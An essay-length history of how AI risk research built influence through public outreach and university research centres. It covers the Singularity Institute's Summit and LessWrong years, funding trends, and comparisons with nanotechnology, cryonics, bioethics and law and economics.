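# Public Outreach and University Research Centres as Ways of Building Influence in AI Risk Research

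## The two routes and how to judge them

AI risk research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and how to prevent one. It is part of the study of existential risk, which covers anything that would wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its long-term potential. The usual worry is that engineers will build a system far more capable than people and give it a goal that is not quite what they wanted. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a critical history of existential risk studies, dates the start of the unified field to the paper containing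 that example.

Most people who do this work call it AI safety, a term with a broad and a narrow meaning. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it should cover every effort to reduce harm from AI, including work on biased algorithms and breaches of privacy. They find that, in practice, researchers and organisations often reserve it for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. The definition matters because a field's boundaries help determine whom officials and journalists consult as its experts.

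### A field without money or standing

In 2000 almost nobody worked on AI risk full time. That July Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with no university education, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. AI Impacts estimated in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* that these two organisations still did nearly all the work on AI risk in 2014, on a combined $1.75 million a year. Singularity Institute staff told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that its total expenses were around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned $80,000, and visiting fellows got room and board, with some also receiving $1,500 a month.

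The early field's ideas held it back, as did its lack of money. Much of the work grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to surpass their biological limits, and a form of utilitarianism that holds that a future with vastly more happy people is vastly better. Beard and Torres think most people, including academics, would find a field with those aims absurd. They offer no survey to support this, but David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, remembers a similar reaction. He told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the field as "very fringe".

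The founders needed researchers and money to produce results, but to attract either they needed results, or at least a reputation. Someone outside had to take an interest first, and it was not obvious whether to look among the public or in the universities.

### Public outreach and academic institutionalisation

Public outreach addresses people outside the research field through conferences, popular books, media appearances, open letters and campaigns. One example is the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that the Singularity Institute began in 2006. Direct outreach presents the case about AI risk. Indirect outreach spreads other ideas, such as better reasoning habits, in the hope that some people will later become interested in AI risk.

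Academic institutionalisation means giving a subject a lasting place in universities, with centres, posts, doctoral students, peer-reviewed papers and courses. Bostrom's institute at Oxford is an early example. Both routes are forms of field-building, which means deliberately adding people, money, organisations and shared questions to a young research field.

Outreach requires few credentials. A speaker or writer only needs to be able to hold an audience, and an event may even pay for itself. The Singularity Institute told GiveWell that the Summit was slightly profitable. Outreach is meant to bring the argument to many people, so that some find it convincing and a few of those give money, change careers or press their representatives. The Singularity Institute also intended its publicity to lead to research. It told GiveWell that its "evangelism" was "laying the groundwork for building an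 FAI team in the future", where FAI means "friendly AI", a system designed to be safe. The obvious weak link is the step from hearing to acting, since people can enjoy a talk about the end of the world and then do nothing about it.

A university centre needs a scholar with a doctorate and publications, a host institution willing to lend its name, and a donor prepared to pay salaries for years before the centre produces much. Scholars publish, win posts and train students, some of whom become professors and reviewers. Ministries that want advice turn to people whose titles they recognise. Transformer attributes much of the public trust in scientists to the slow parts of this process, peer review and years of training, and cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults expressed confidence that scientists act in the public interest. The survey concerned scientists in general,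 so it supports the value of the title more than the value of any particular centre.

The drawbacks of the university route are mostly slowness and, lately, a lack of computing power. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. That is a long wait for people who expect dangerous systems within a few years. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, far beyond a computer science department's means. Pay is also an obstacle, since a doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

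Looking for theory on how new fields win acceptance, MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser interviewed the sociologist Scott Frickel in 2014 (*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). Frickel and Neil Gross had proposed a general theory of such movements in 2005. They argued that a movement is more likely to arise when high-status scholars are already unhappy with the prevailing ideas. It does better if it has access to money, jobs and prestige, if its members have places to meet potential recruits repeatedly, and if they relate their ideas to the existing concerns of the field they want to change. Frickel and Gross offered these propositions as a starting point, drawn from case studies rather than a systematic comparison. Frickel also called it largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science, because somebody has to organise support for them.

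If they are right, the contrast between the two routes is less sharp than it looks. A yearly conference is a place to meet recruits, a university post provides prestige and a salary, and a movement presumably wants both. The real conflict may be over how to present AI risk. Papers written to satisfy reviewers will not draw a large public audience, and the stories that do can put off the computer scientists whose agreement the field needs.

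### Who pays

The early money came from a few rich individuals. *Timeline of AI safety*, a public chronology, lists PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel and Skype developer Jaan Tallinn as the key funders before 2013. Thiel seems to have stopped giving in this area after 2015. Elon Musk was a later donor. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made AI safety one of its priorities. It has since become by far the largest funder, and it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

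Funding has grown greatly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects earlier estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019, though the later figure covers only spending linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. Some of these commitments will take years to spend, so they are not exactly comparable with the annual budgets of 2014.

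Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives a wider view, though it describes many of its figures as best guesses. It puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $409 million, which is higher than the foundation's own figure because it counts more programmes. Even allowing for some double counting, that is around 70 per cent of all the 2025 giving the bulletin has figures for. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, comes next at $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, long financed by Tallinn and since 2026 by Moskovitz too, gave $35 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a newcomer. The bulletin forecasts that it will give $250 million in 2026, but by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants.

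This concentration matters for judging the two routes because the same donors often pay for both. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Tallinn as a past donor and describes him as a co-founder of a research centre at Cambridge and of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation known for its open letters. Coefficient Giving supports both universities and nonprofits, and Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. A large grant therefore shows that one of a handful of funders was convinced, but it is weak evidence that anyone else was.

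The table gives the main dates, most of them from *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute |
| 2002 | Bostrom publishes his paper on existential risks |
| 2005 | The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
| 2014 | Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appears; the Future of Life Institute starts work |
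| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a priority; the Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at Berkeley |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | The Future of Life Institute's open letter starts a wave of calls for a pause; 28 countries sign a declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain |
| 2024 | The Future of Humanity Institute closes |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in a single year |

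### Reach, credibility and policy influence

"Influence" is too vague to test, so it helps to divide it into parts. One part is reach, which is how many people, and which people, encounter the case about AI risk. Ticket sales, book sales, viewing figures and opinion polls are all evidence of reach. Who the people are matters as much as how many there are, so it is hard to rank a talk to 200 machine learning students against a video with 200,000 views without knowing what the organisers wanted.

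Credibility is how far researchers, officials and the public treat an organisation's claims as worth weighing. The usual signs are citations, academic posts and invitations to give evidence, but how much they show depends on who gives them. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community from outside and described how community-building and the production of knowledge reinforce each other through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites their study for the point that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. In such a community, a paper can collect citations from its author's friends, so a citation from a sceptic, or a job offer from a department with no prior interest in the subject, is much stronger evidence of credibility.

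Policy influence is a traceable effect on what governments discuss, fund, legislate or enforce. Showing it requires a specific official act, such as a law, a budget line or a new agency, and a link from that act to the organisation, such as a minister naming it as the source or a clause repeating the wording of its proposal. Ahmed and colleagues observe that members of the community have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and conclude that this secures them a continuing say in debates about AI. It probably does, but a person's presence in an office shows only that influence was possible, and a claim of policy influence still requires evidence of an official act.

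### Why the effects are hard to measure

Most of the evidence comes from the organisations themselves, which have donors to satisfy and decide which numbers to publish. Their figures can mislead without any dishonesty. For example, an institute that reports 1,000 attendees may not have checked how many of them also came the year before.

A subtler problem is that organisations mostly hear from the people they won over. Suppose an institute holds a conference for 1,000 people and counts 100 new supporters over the following year, 60 of whom attended. It can truthfully say that 60 per cent of its new supporters came through the conference. But that figure leaves out the 940 attendees who did not join, and it does not show how many of the 60 would have joined without the conference. Now suppose the organisers had turned away another 1,000 applicants, chosen at random, and 35 of them joined anyway.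 The conference then gained the institute about 25 supporters, not 60. This difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action is called the counterfactual effect.

Some events also raise attention for everyone. Suppose a startling new chatbot comes out before the next conference, and this time 180 of the attendees join, as do 150 of the people turned away. Recruitment among attendees has tripled, but the conference's own contribution, which is the difference between the two groups, has risen only from 25 to 30.

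Something like this happened in late 2022. *Timeline of AI safety* treats the release of ChatGPT as the point when the profile of AI, and with it AI safety, began to rise steeply. Ahmed and colleagues partly credit the ideas' reaching the mainstream that year to money from the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November. The Future of Life Institute's letter followed within months, and the British summit before the end of 2023. Each of these could have helped cause what came after it, but we can't tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

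Hardly any organisation has a thousand rejected applicants to use as a comparison group. The next best comparison is often with a similar group that took the other route, or with the same measure taken before ChatGPT came out. If neither is available, the next best evidence is testimony from someone with no stake in the answer, such as an official who explains in writing why a government acted.

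## Earlier fields that sought publicity before scientific standing

Other young fields had to choose between public outreach and university research long before AI risk research did. To help Open Philanthropy learn from them, Muehlhauser (2017) studied eight in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, including bioethics, environmentalism, animal advocacy and the conservative legal movement. Two of the eight, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, had hardly grown in decades, and Muehlhauser suspected this was partly because they sought publicity early.

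He chose the eight cases partly for their likeness to AI risk research as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and partly because good histories existed, so they are not a random sample. He gave only bioethics "a fairly thorough look". He calls the other investigations quicker and more impressionistic, mostly gives no sources for individual claims in them, and warns that they are "even more likely to be mistaken". He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement.

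Muehlhauser had also led MIRI's move away from public outreach in 2013, when he was its director, and the lesson he drew from nanotechnology is roughly the one that would justify that decision. He may still be right, but his account needs checking against the many others of nanotechnology.

### How publicity might stunt a field

In the mechanism Muehlhauser proposes, advocates write for a broad audience before they have done much technical work, and the press covers them. This irritates scientists in the nearest established field, who see people without results getting more attention than they do. Some of these scientists also suspect that the attention is bringing in large sums of money, though in both of these cases it wasn't.

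The advocates also dismiss the established field, which makes the resentment worse. Scientists in that field then respond with what sociologists call boundary work, which means trying to mark rivals or newcomers as outside science. They might call the newcomers frauds, for example, or keep them out of professional societies. This hurts the new field because the offended scientists are the people it most needs. For molecular nanotechnology, chemists were the natural recruits and chemistry was the obvious place to look for research money.

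### Eric Drexler and the chemists

In 1986 K. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Engines of Creation*. The book described "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would bond atoms in almost any stable pattern and could build copies of themselves. Drexler expected them to bring clean manufacturing, space settlement and very long lives. He also warned that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines pose basic threats to people", so the book was an early popular warning about AI as well.

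The order of events fits the mechanism only loosely. The historian W. Patrick McCray points out in *California Dreamin'* that Drexler had set out the idea in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before the book. Drexler then earned a doctorate in 1991 and published a technical treatise, *Nanosystems*, in 1992. In McCray's view, the publicity, combined with his lack of ordinary laboratory work, made Drexler so controversial among scientists by the early 1990s.

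Technical scrutiny of nanotechnology lagged well behind the press coverage. *Whole Earth Review* ran a debate between a science journalist and Drexler, *Nanotechnology Critique* (Garfinkel and Drexler, 1990). Its introduction remarked that public criticism of the technology's feasibility had until then been "nonexistent". Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded a nonprofit, the Foresight Institute, to promote and discuss the technology. About 150 people came to its first conference in 1989, according to MIT Technology Review, and more than half of the talks were on subjects such as policy and the theory of computation.

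Drexler's most damaging critic was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Smalley read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later told Drexler that the book had started his own journey in nanotechnology. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. He said a machine would need many tiny "fingers" to control a reaction atom by atom, but the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms would stick to them.

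The Foresight Institute dates Drexler's open letter in reply to April 2003. That December *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed it and three further letters in *Nanotechnology*, introduced by Baum (2003). Drexler called the fingers a straw man, because assemblers would position whole reactive molecules and, like enzymes, would not need fingers. Smalley took this to mean that assemblers would use something like enzymes as tools, and answered that known enzymes work in water, where they cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler replied that his machines would contain no enzymes. They would bring molecules together mechanically, and the atoms inside each molecule would stay attached to their neighbours without needing to be held. Precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions, and engineers could choose molecules that suited the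 method. In the last letter Smalley objected that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that controlling it would take something very like an enzyme. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably. Neither man had an experiment that could settle the dispute.

The letters were bitter. Drexler opened by accusing Smalley of "public misrepresentation". The Foresight Institute announced the exchange in *Nobel Winner Smalley Responds to Drexler's Challenge*, which said that Smalley "Fails to Defend National Nanotech Policy". Smalley wrote to Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children". He had just read essays by schoolchildren in Houston, many of whom were afraid of self-replicating robots.

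This is good evidence of hostility but poor evidence that the advocates' disparagement started it. By 2003 the quarrel was more than a decade old, and Muehlhauser gives no earlier examples. Smalley's complaint also differed from the one in the proposed mechanism. According to Baum, Smalley believed that talk of the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology, so he objected to the warnings themselves, not just to their coming before the science. Publishing more papers first would not have removed that objection, which is a problem for any field whose purpose is to warn people.

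People other than the chemists also did boundary work. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that both men used the magazine to contest what counted as nanotechnology, and that such publications helped create the controversy by turning a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed camps.

### Who got the nanotechnology money

President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme, in January 2000. Muehlhauser writes that Drexler was largely excluded from it, but mistakenly says that President George W. Bush created it in 2003. Bush signed a law on 3 December 2003 that provided $3.7 billion for research at the molecular scale. According to McCray, the officials and scientists who put the initiative together in the late 1990s largely ignored Drexler's contribution. Drexler's later exchange with Smalley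 therefore can't explain the original exclusion.

It may have mattered for the 2003 law, which Bush signed two days after the letters appeared. The writer Ed Regis, whom Open Philanthropy quotes in the notes to Muehlhauser's study, says the bill at first promised to make Drexler's agenda a national priority. In the end it set aside no money for molecular manufacturing, and most of the money went to new materials made with variations on conventional chemistry.

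Drexler's publicity probably still helped to raise that money. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that when politicians discussed the industrial promise of nanotechnology, they were thinking of molecular manufacturing, not stain-free trousers. McCray also credits Drexler with stimulating policymakers' interest. Neither source measures the effect. If they are right, Drexler reached a wide audience and even gained some influence over policy, but the funding went to scientists with more credibility.

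### Cryonics

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. It made front-page news in January 1967, when Californian enthusiasts froze James Bedford, a retired psychology professor. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that companies had preserved only about 250 people by 2015.

Cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue, used much cruder methods to separate their field from cryonics. They reportedly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and urged California's funeral regulator to investigate cryonics and shut it down. Most of this account comes from an article by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, which Muehlhauser warns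 may be biased.

This second failure adds less to the argument than it normally would, because cryonics and nanotechnology were closely linked. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* had a chapter on how molecular machines might repair frozen tissue, cryonicists were among his first enthusiasts, and two prominent supporters of cryonics joined the Foresight Institute's board. McCray thinks the association hurt Drexler's standing with academic scientists. Some of the scorn for nanotechnology may have been a reaction to cryonics.

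### Were the claims simply too doubtful?

Muehlhauser himself raises a simpler explanation, that the two fields' slow growth may be "entirely explained by the questionable feasibility" of what they promised. He says he is "very uncertain" whether publicity and hostility had much effect on either field.

Cryonics has never revived anyone, so scientists had reason to avoid it even if they did not feel slighted. The technical case against nanotechnology is less clear. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a brief review of the successor to Drexler's original idea, found no scientific consensus on whether it could work even in principle. In 2006, a National Academy of Sciences committee identified no specific errors in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive,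 though its report gave the subject only two pages and cited very little. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a researcher's guess of a 4 to 5 per cent chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040.

Investors were sceptical too. According to *Support for nanobots shrinking* (2003), businesses, governments and universities had by then invested enormous sums in nanotechnology, but nobody had invested much in Drexler's version. Companies had little reason to protect the status of chemists, so some would presumably have funded his version if they had seen a product within reach.

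Doubt may not be the only cause, however. Drexler told Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014*, that there had been pressure first to prevent the 2006 assessment and then to make it negative. The committee recommended funding experiments, but by Drexler's account the recommendation disappeared from the executive summary and got little attention. He is not a neutral source. Still, a doubtful idea that an official committee thinks worth testing would normally get a small research budget. The field may have lost that money because of boundary work, though boundary work probably did not prevent anyone from building a working assembler.

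The exclusion was also never complete. Mainstream scientists attended the Foresight Institute's conferences, and university researchers accepted its prizes. By 2016 Drexler was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (Open Philanthropy, 2016), so people working on AI risk could easily draw on his experience.

### Bioethics and law and economics

The academic successes in Muehlhauser's study cost surprisingly little. He estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Two centres did much of the early work. Rockefeller money helped start the Hastings Center in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University in 1971. Within three years, the Georgetown institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Scholars at Georgetown wrote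 the field's standard textbook and most of the Belmont Report, an influential government statement on research with human subjects.

In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent did. Muehlhauser's impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without the early donors, though he says it is hard to be sure.

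Bioethicists also met boundary work. When Senator Walter Mondale proposed a national commission on medicine and ethics in 1968, the heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard called the idea "an insult to your doctors". Another surgeon could not see how theologians, lawyers and philosophers would help. The surgeons lost the argument. According to the historian Robert Baker, on whom Muehlhauser relies, this was because the American Medical Association had for decades left ethics to each doctor's conscience, so when scandals and new technology forced the government to act, it had to look elsewhere for experts. In Europe, where medical associations had kept their authority over ethics, bioethicists remained much less important. This comparison suggests that bioethicists needed both good scholarship and the absence of an established authority on medical ethics to gain influence.

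Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, grew out of the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Henry Manne, a law professor and the field's leading organiser, ran courses in economics for other law professors and for judges. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one. His fellowships put 33 economics students through law school, and 16 of them found academic posts. Conservative foundations, led by the John M. Olin Foundation, gave at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989, much of it for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had these programmes, other law schools felt pressure to start their own.

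These successful fields did not always put scholarship first or stay polite. The Hastings Center stayed outside the universities, on the advice of John D. Rockefeller III, and the institute at Georgetown produced television programmes. Manne's courses for judges were outreach to a small, powerful audience. The economists weren't tactful. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled colleagues spending six weeks on family law and then explaining that everyone in the field was "100 percent wrong". Lawyers tolerated this, perhaps because the criticism came in articles they could answer.

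Publicity has also worked for some movements. Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) sold millions of copies. When an Open Philanthropy colleague of Muehlhauser's asked about 40 leaders in animal welfare what had drawn them to the cause, more than half named the book. But Singer wanted readers to change how they treated animals, which they could do without new laboratory results.

The same difference weakens the comparison between Drexler and the bioethicists. A philosopher can produce a useful analysis of consent in a year, and an economist can publish on bankruptcy law even sooner. Drexler could not have produced results that quickly, even with more tact or money, because his central claim was about a machine that nobody knew how to build. AI risk researchers were in much the same position in the early 2000s, since the systems they worried about did not exist.

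## The Singularity Institute's years of public outreach, 2000 to 2013

The Singularity Institute at first intended to build a safe AI itself. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated purpose on US tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 it started developing Flare, a programming language for that project, but abandoned it two years later. Until 2004 the institute was essentially just Yudkowsky. In 2003 he told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book about rationality to attract talent.

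The institute made Tyler Emerson its executive director in 2004 and moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. That winter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000. By 2006 the institute's work was mostly outreach, and it remained so until early 2013, as the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* acknowledges.

Muehlhauser, who became director in late 2011, explained the change in July 2012 in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He wrote that a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year, and enough people worried about AI risk that some of them might be brilliant mathematicians. The institute first had to build a movement to get both, he argued. He was writing with hindsight, but Yudkowsky's plan for a recruiting book shows that he already had the idea in 2003. By this reasoning, outreach succeeded only if it brought in researchers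 and the money to pay them.

### The Singularity Summit

The institute's best-known outreach was a conference about the "singularity". Yudkowsky used the word to mean an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design and soon becomes far more capable than any human. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who helped start the conference, used it to mean the accelerating progress of technology in general.

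MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders. But when the blog Fight Aging! called the institute the main force behind the first Summit, in May 2006, Emerson wrote to correct it. He said that it was a Stanford University event and that the institute was one of three co-sponsors, according to Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. An account in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* mentions more than 1,800 filled seats and another 1,000 people on the waiting list.

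Three years later, Forbes (2009) counted more than 800 people at the New York Summit, where a weekend ticket cost $498. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) put attendance at about 1,000. The institute expected the Summit to spread its message, raise money and sometimes bring a top researcher to the subject.

The Singularity Summit was not very good at spreading the institute's message, because many of the speakers did not share it. At Stanford, Sebastian Thrun, the head of the university's AI laboratory, mostly described the robot car with which his team had won a race the year before. He "had little to say about the Singularity per se", according to *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blogger's report. The same report described the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as one of the less hostile sceptics. The announcement, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, also listed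 Drexler, Bostrom and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, a critic of such technologies, who was to appear from Maine as a life-size three-dimensional image.

The New Atlantis described an air of "celebrity worship" at the 2009 Summit. The last panel was about the speakers' personalities, and on the first day Kurzweil came on stage with a pad of paper and gave his passing thoughts on other people's talks. *The Singularity Wars*, a 2013 history by a supporter of the institute, called the Summit "always off-topic". By its account, the institute mainly gained an appearance of seriousness from the famous people who agreed to speak.

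The Summit did bring in a few valuable people. The philosopher David Chalmers spoke in 2009, and MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* credits his two papers on the singularity with introducing the topic to mainstream philosophers. Muehlhauser also named Tomer Kagan, who came through the Summit and became a donor and board member. In an interview published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn called the Summit a valuable place to discuss and spread the ideas. Chalmers's papers are the best evidence that the Summit added to the subject's credibility, since he was already an established philosopher. But the institute named only a handful of such people after seven Summits, and some of them might have taken up the subject anyway.

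### LessWrong and the Harry Potter novel

Yudkowsky had meanwhile concluded that he was attracting the wrong audience. His early writing drew people interested in future technology. When he gave them basic arguments, such as that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, their replies read like free association, according to the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*. He decided to look first for people who wanted to reason better, and to make the case about AI to them later.

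Muehlhauser gave a further reason in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. Researchers in most fields can correct their mistakes by experiment, but nobody can try out an intelligence explosion. He therefore thought the people working on it needed to be unusually good at reasoning.

Yudkowsky wrote his essays on reasoning first for Overcoming Bias, a blog, and from 2009 for LessWrong, a community website. The main collection, the Sequences, covers subjects such as probability and common errors of judgement. By 2011 LessWrong had over 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in more than 25 places. The institute wanted recruits and donations from the site, and also got some research from it. When Yudkowsky posted open problems in decision theory, the study of how to choose well, readers suggested solutions and improved on each other's.

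The novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, was an even less direct approach. Yudkowsky published it free online, chapter by chapter. Its version of Harry has had a scientific education and investigates magic by experiment. Muehlhauser had not expected it to achieve much, but he came to believe that it had brought in perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money raised in the institute's 2011 summer drive. He did not explain how he reached this estimate.

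The main resource this outreach used was Yudkowsky's time. He had done more than anyone else on the theory of friendly AI, but he spent much of 2006 to 2012 writing about other things. He stayed on salary while he wrote the novel. Under the 2011 plan, he would finish two books on rationality before returning to AI.

### Doubts about the research

Drexler's publicity had made enemies among chemists, whereas scientists more often ignored the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky, who ran GiveWell with a colleague, told the institute's staff in a 2011 GiveWell interview that the people best placed to work on its problems were "more or less ignoring you". He said that many impressive people had spoken at the Summit, but few endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. Its publications were in philosophy, whose relevance he questioned, and it had no patents or successful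 products.

Karnofsky had written in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks, that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, and that interested readers should consider going to the Summit.

The staff replied that Thiel and Tallinn supported them, and that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas without finding one. The staff were also trying to publish in academic journals to prove themselves. But they were wary of patents and products, because advances useful for AI in general could help somebody build a dangerous AI.

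By the end of that year Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, had decided that writing journal papers was usually not worth the effort. In March 2011 he had argued that they would make the institute more credible and help other researchers understand its problems. When a LessWrong reader asked what he would do about the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor", he answered that he had once shared the concern. He said, "At Singularity Institute, we're not trying to get tenure," and added that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts than the journals, that reviewers disliked ideas that sounded weird, and that a paper took between four months and two years to appear.

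He also thought that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written", because the ideas were still in blog posts, emails and people's heads. This rather undermined his defence. A blog post can be as rigorous as a journal article, but much of the institute's work was not written up clearly anywhere, so outsiders could not judge it.

A few academics admired the research. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, said it was of high quality and used some of Yudkowsky's essays in his game theory classes. He was not a neutral observer, since he had spoken at the Summit and was writing a book about the singularity.

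### Holden Karnofsky's assessment

In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) published a long assessment of the institute on LessWrong. He advised against donating to the institute and thought that withholding money would probably do more for its mission than giving.

Part of Karnofsky's case was about AI. Even if the institute designed an AI to pursue a friendly goal, and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the argument that it was safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because nobody would have tested the theory before the world's future depended on it. He also thought the institute had neglected a safer design by assuming that an advanced AI would be an "agent", which carries out actions. It could instead be a "tool", which only recommends them, as Google Maps does when it shows a driver a good route that the driver can ignore. And he expected AI to develop in such unforeseen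 ways that any theory of friendliness written in 2012 would probably prove irrelevant.

Karnofsky's criticisms of the organisation are more relevant to its outreach. He wrote that the institute had published an enormous amount, yet he had never found a clear answer to his main objections. Its best-known supporters did not seem to agree with it. From watching Thiel and Kurzweil speak at Summits, he got the impression that Thiel wanted faster innovation and that Kurzweil expected openness and strong institutions to keep AI safe. The staff seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but did not have the achievements he would expect of such people. They spent much of their time on LessWrong and rationality training, which neither advanced the theory nor reached the people most likely to build AI. The theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget, also troubled him.

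Muehlhauser conceded many of the points about management. He recalled in the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, that he had phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment. Most of them told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote in the same comments that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would do it had not succeeded either.

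In his full reply, Muehlhauser said that two former employees had taken the money, that the institute had won judgments against both for the full amount, and that at least three staff members now checked the accounts. He admitted that the institute had few impressive endorsements and had not tried very hard to get them. But he pointed out that the leading AI textbook discussed AI risk and Yudkowsky's work over several pages, while leaving out machine ethics, a much larger academic field. The textbook's coverage was a real sign of credibility. Peter Norvig, one of its two authors, had spoken at a Summit, so the conference may have helped bring about the coverage, though Muehlhauser did not claim that it had.

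He was less willing to concede on AI. He argued that a tool could have hidden dangers of its own, and that finding them would take the same expertise. He also argued that agents would be more powerful than tools, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent.

He conceded nothing on outreach. He thought the Sequences and the novel had raised awareness of AI risk more than a set of clear academic papers normally would, though he said this was only his impression. He also saw a useful division of labour with the Future of Humanity Institute, which could offer Oxford's credibility while his own institute found unusual recruits in unusual ways. Bostrom similarly said that an academic base made it easier to reach scholars, policymakers and the media, while an independent group could more easily hire people with unusual backgrounds.

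Karnofsky's assessment is good evidence of how the institute looked to an informed outsider who accepted that the subject mattered. It is weaker evidence of what AI researchers thought, since he was not one. He also said that his colleagues at GiveWell had not necessarily examined each of his arguments. Muehlhauser's defence depended on how many recruits or donors the outreach had produced, which Karnofsky did not measure.

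### Selling the Summit and turning to mathematics

In late 2011 Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded as a school for new technologies, offered to buy the Summit. The deal, which included the "Singularity" brand, closed in December 2012, and the institute changed its name to MIRI early the next year. It put most of the proceeds into a fund for researchers working on friendly AI. The institute had also moved its rationality training into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. The timing was partly luck. Muehlhauser later said that the institute would have kept running the Summit if nobody had bought it.

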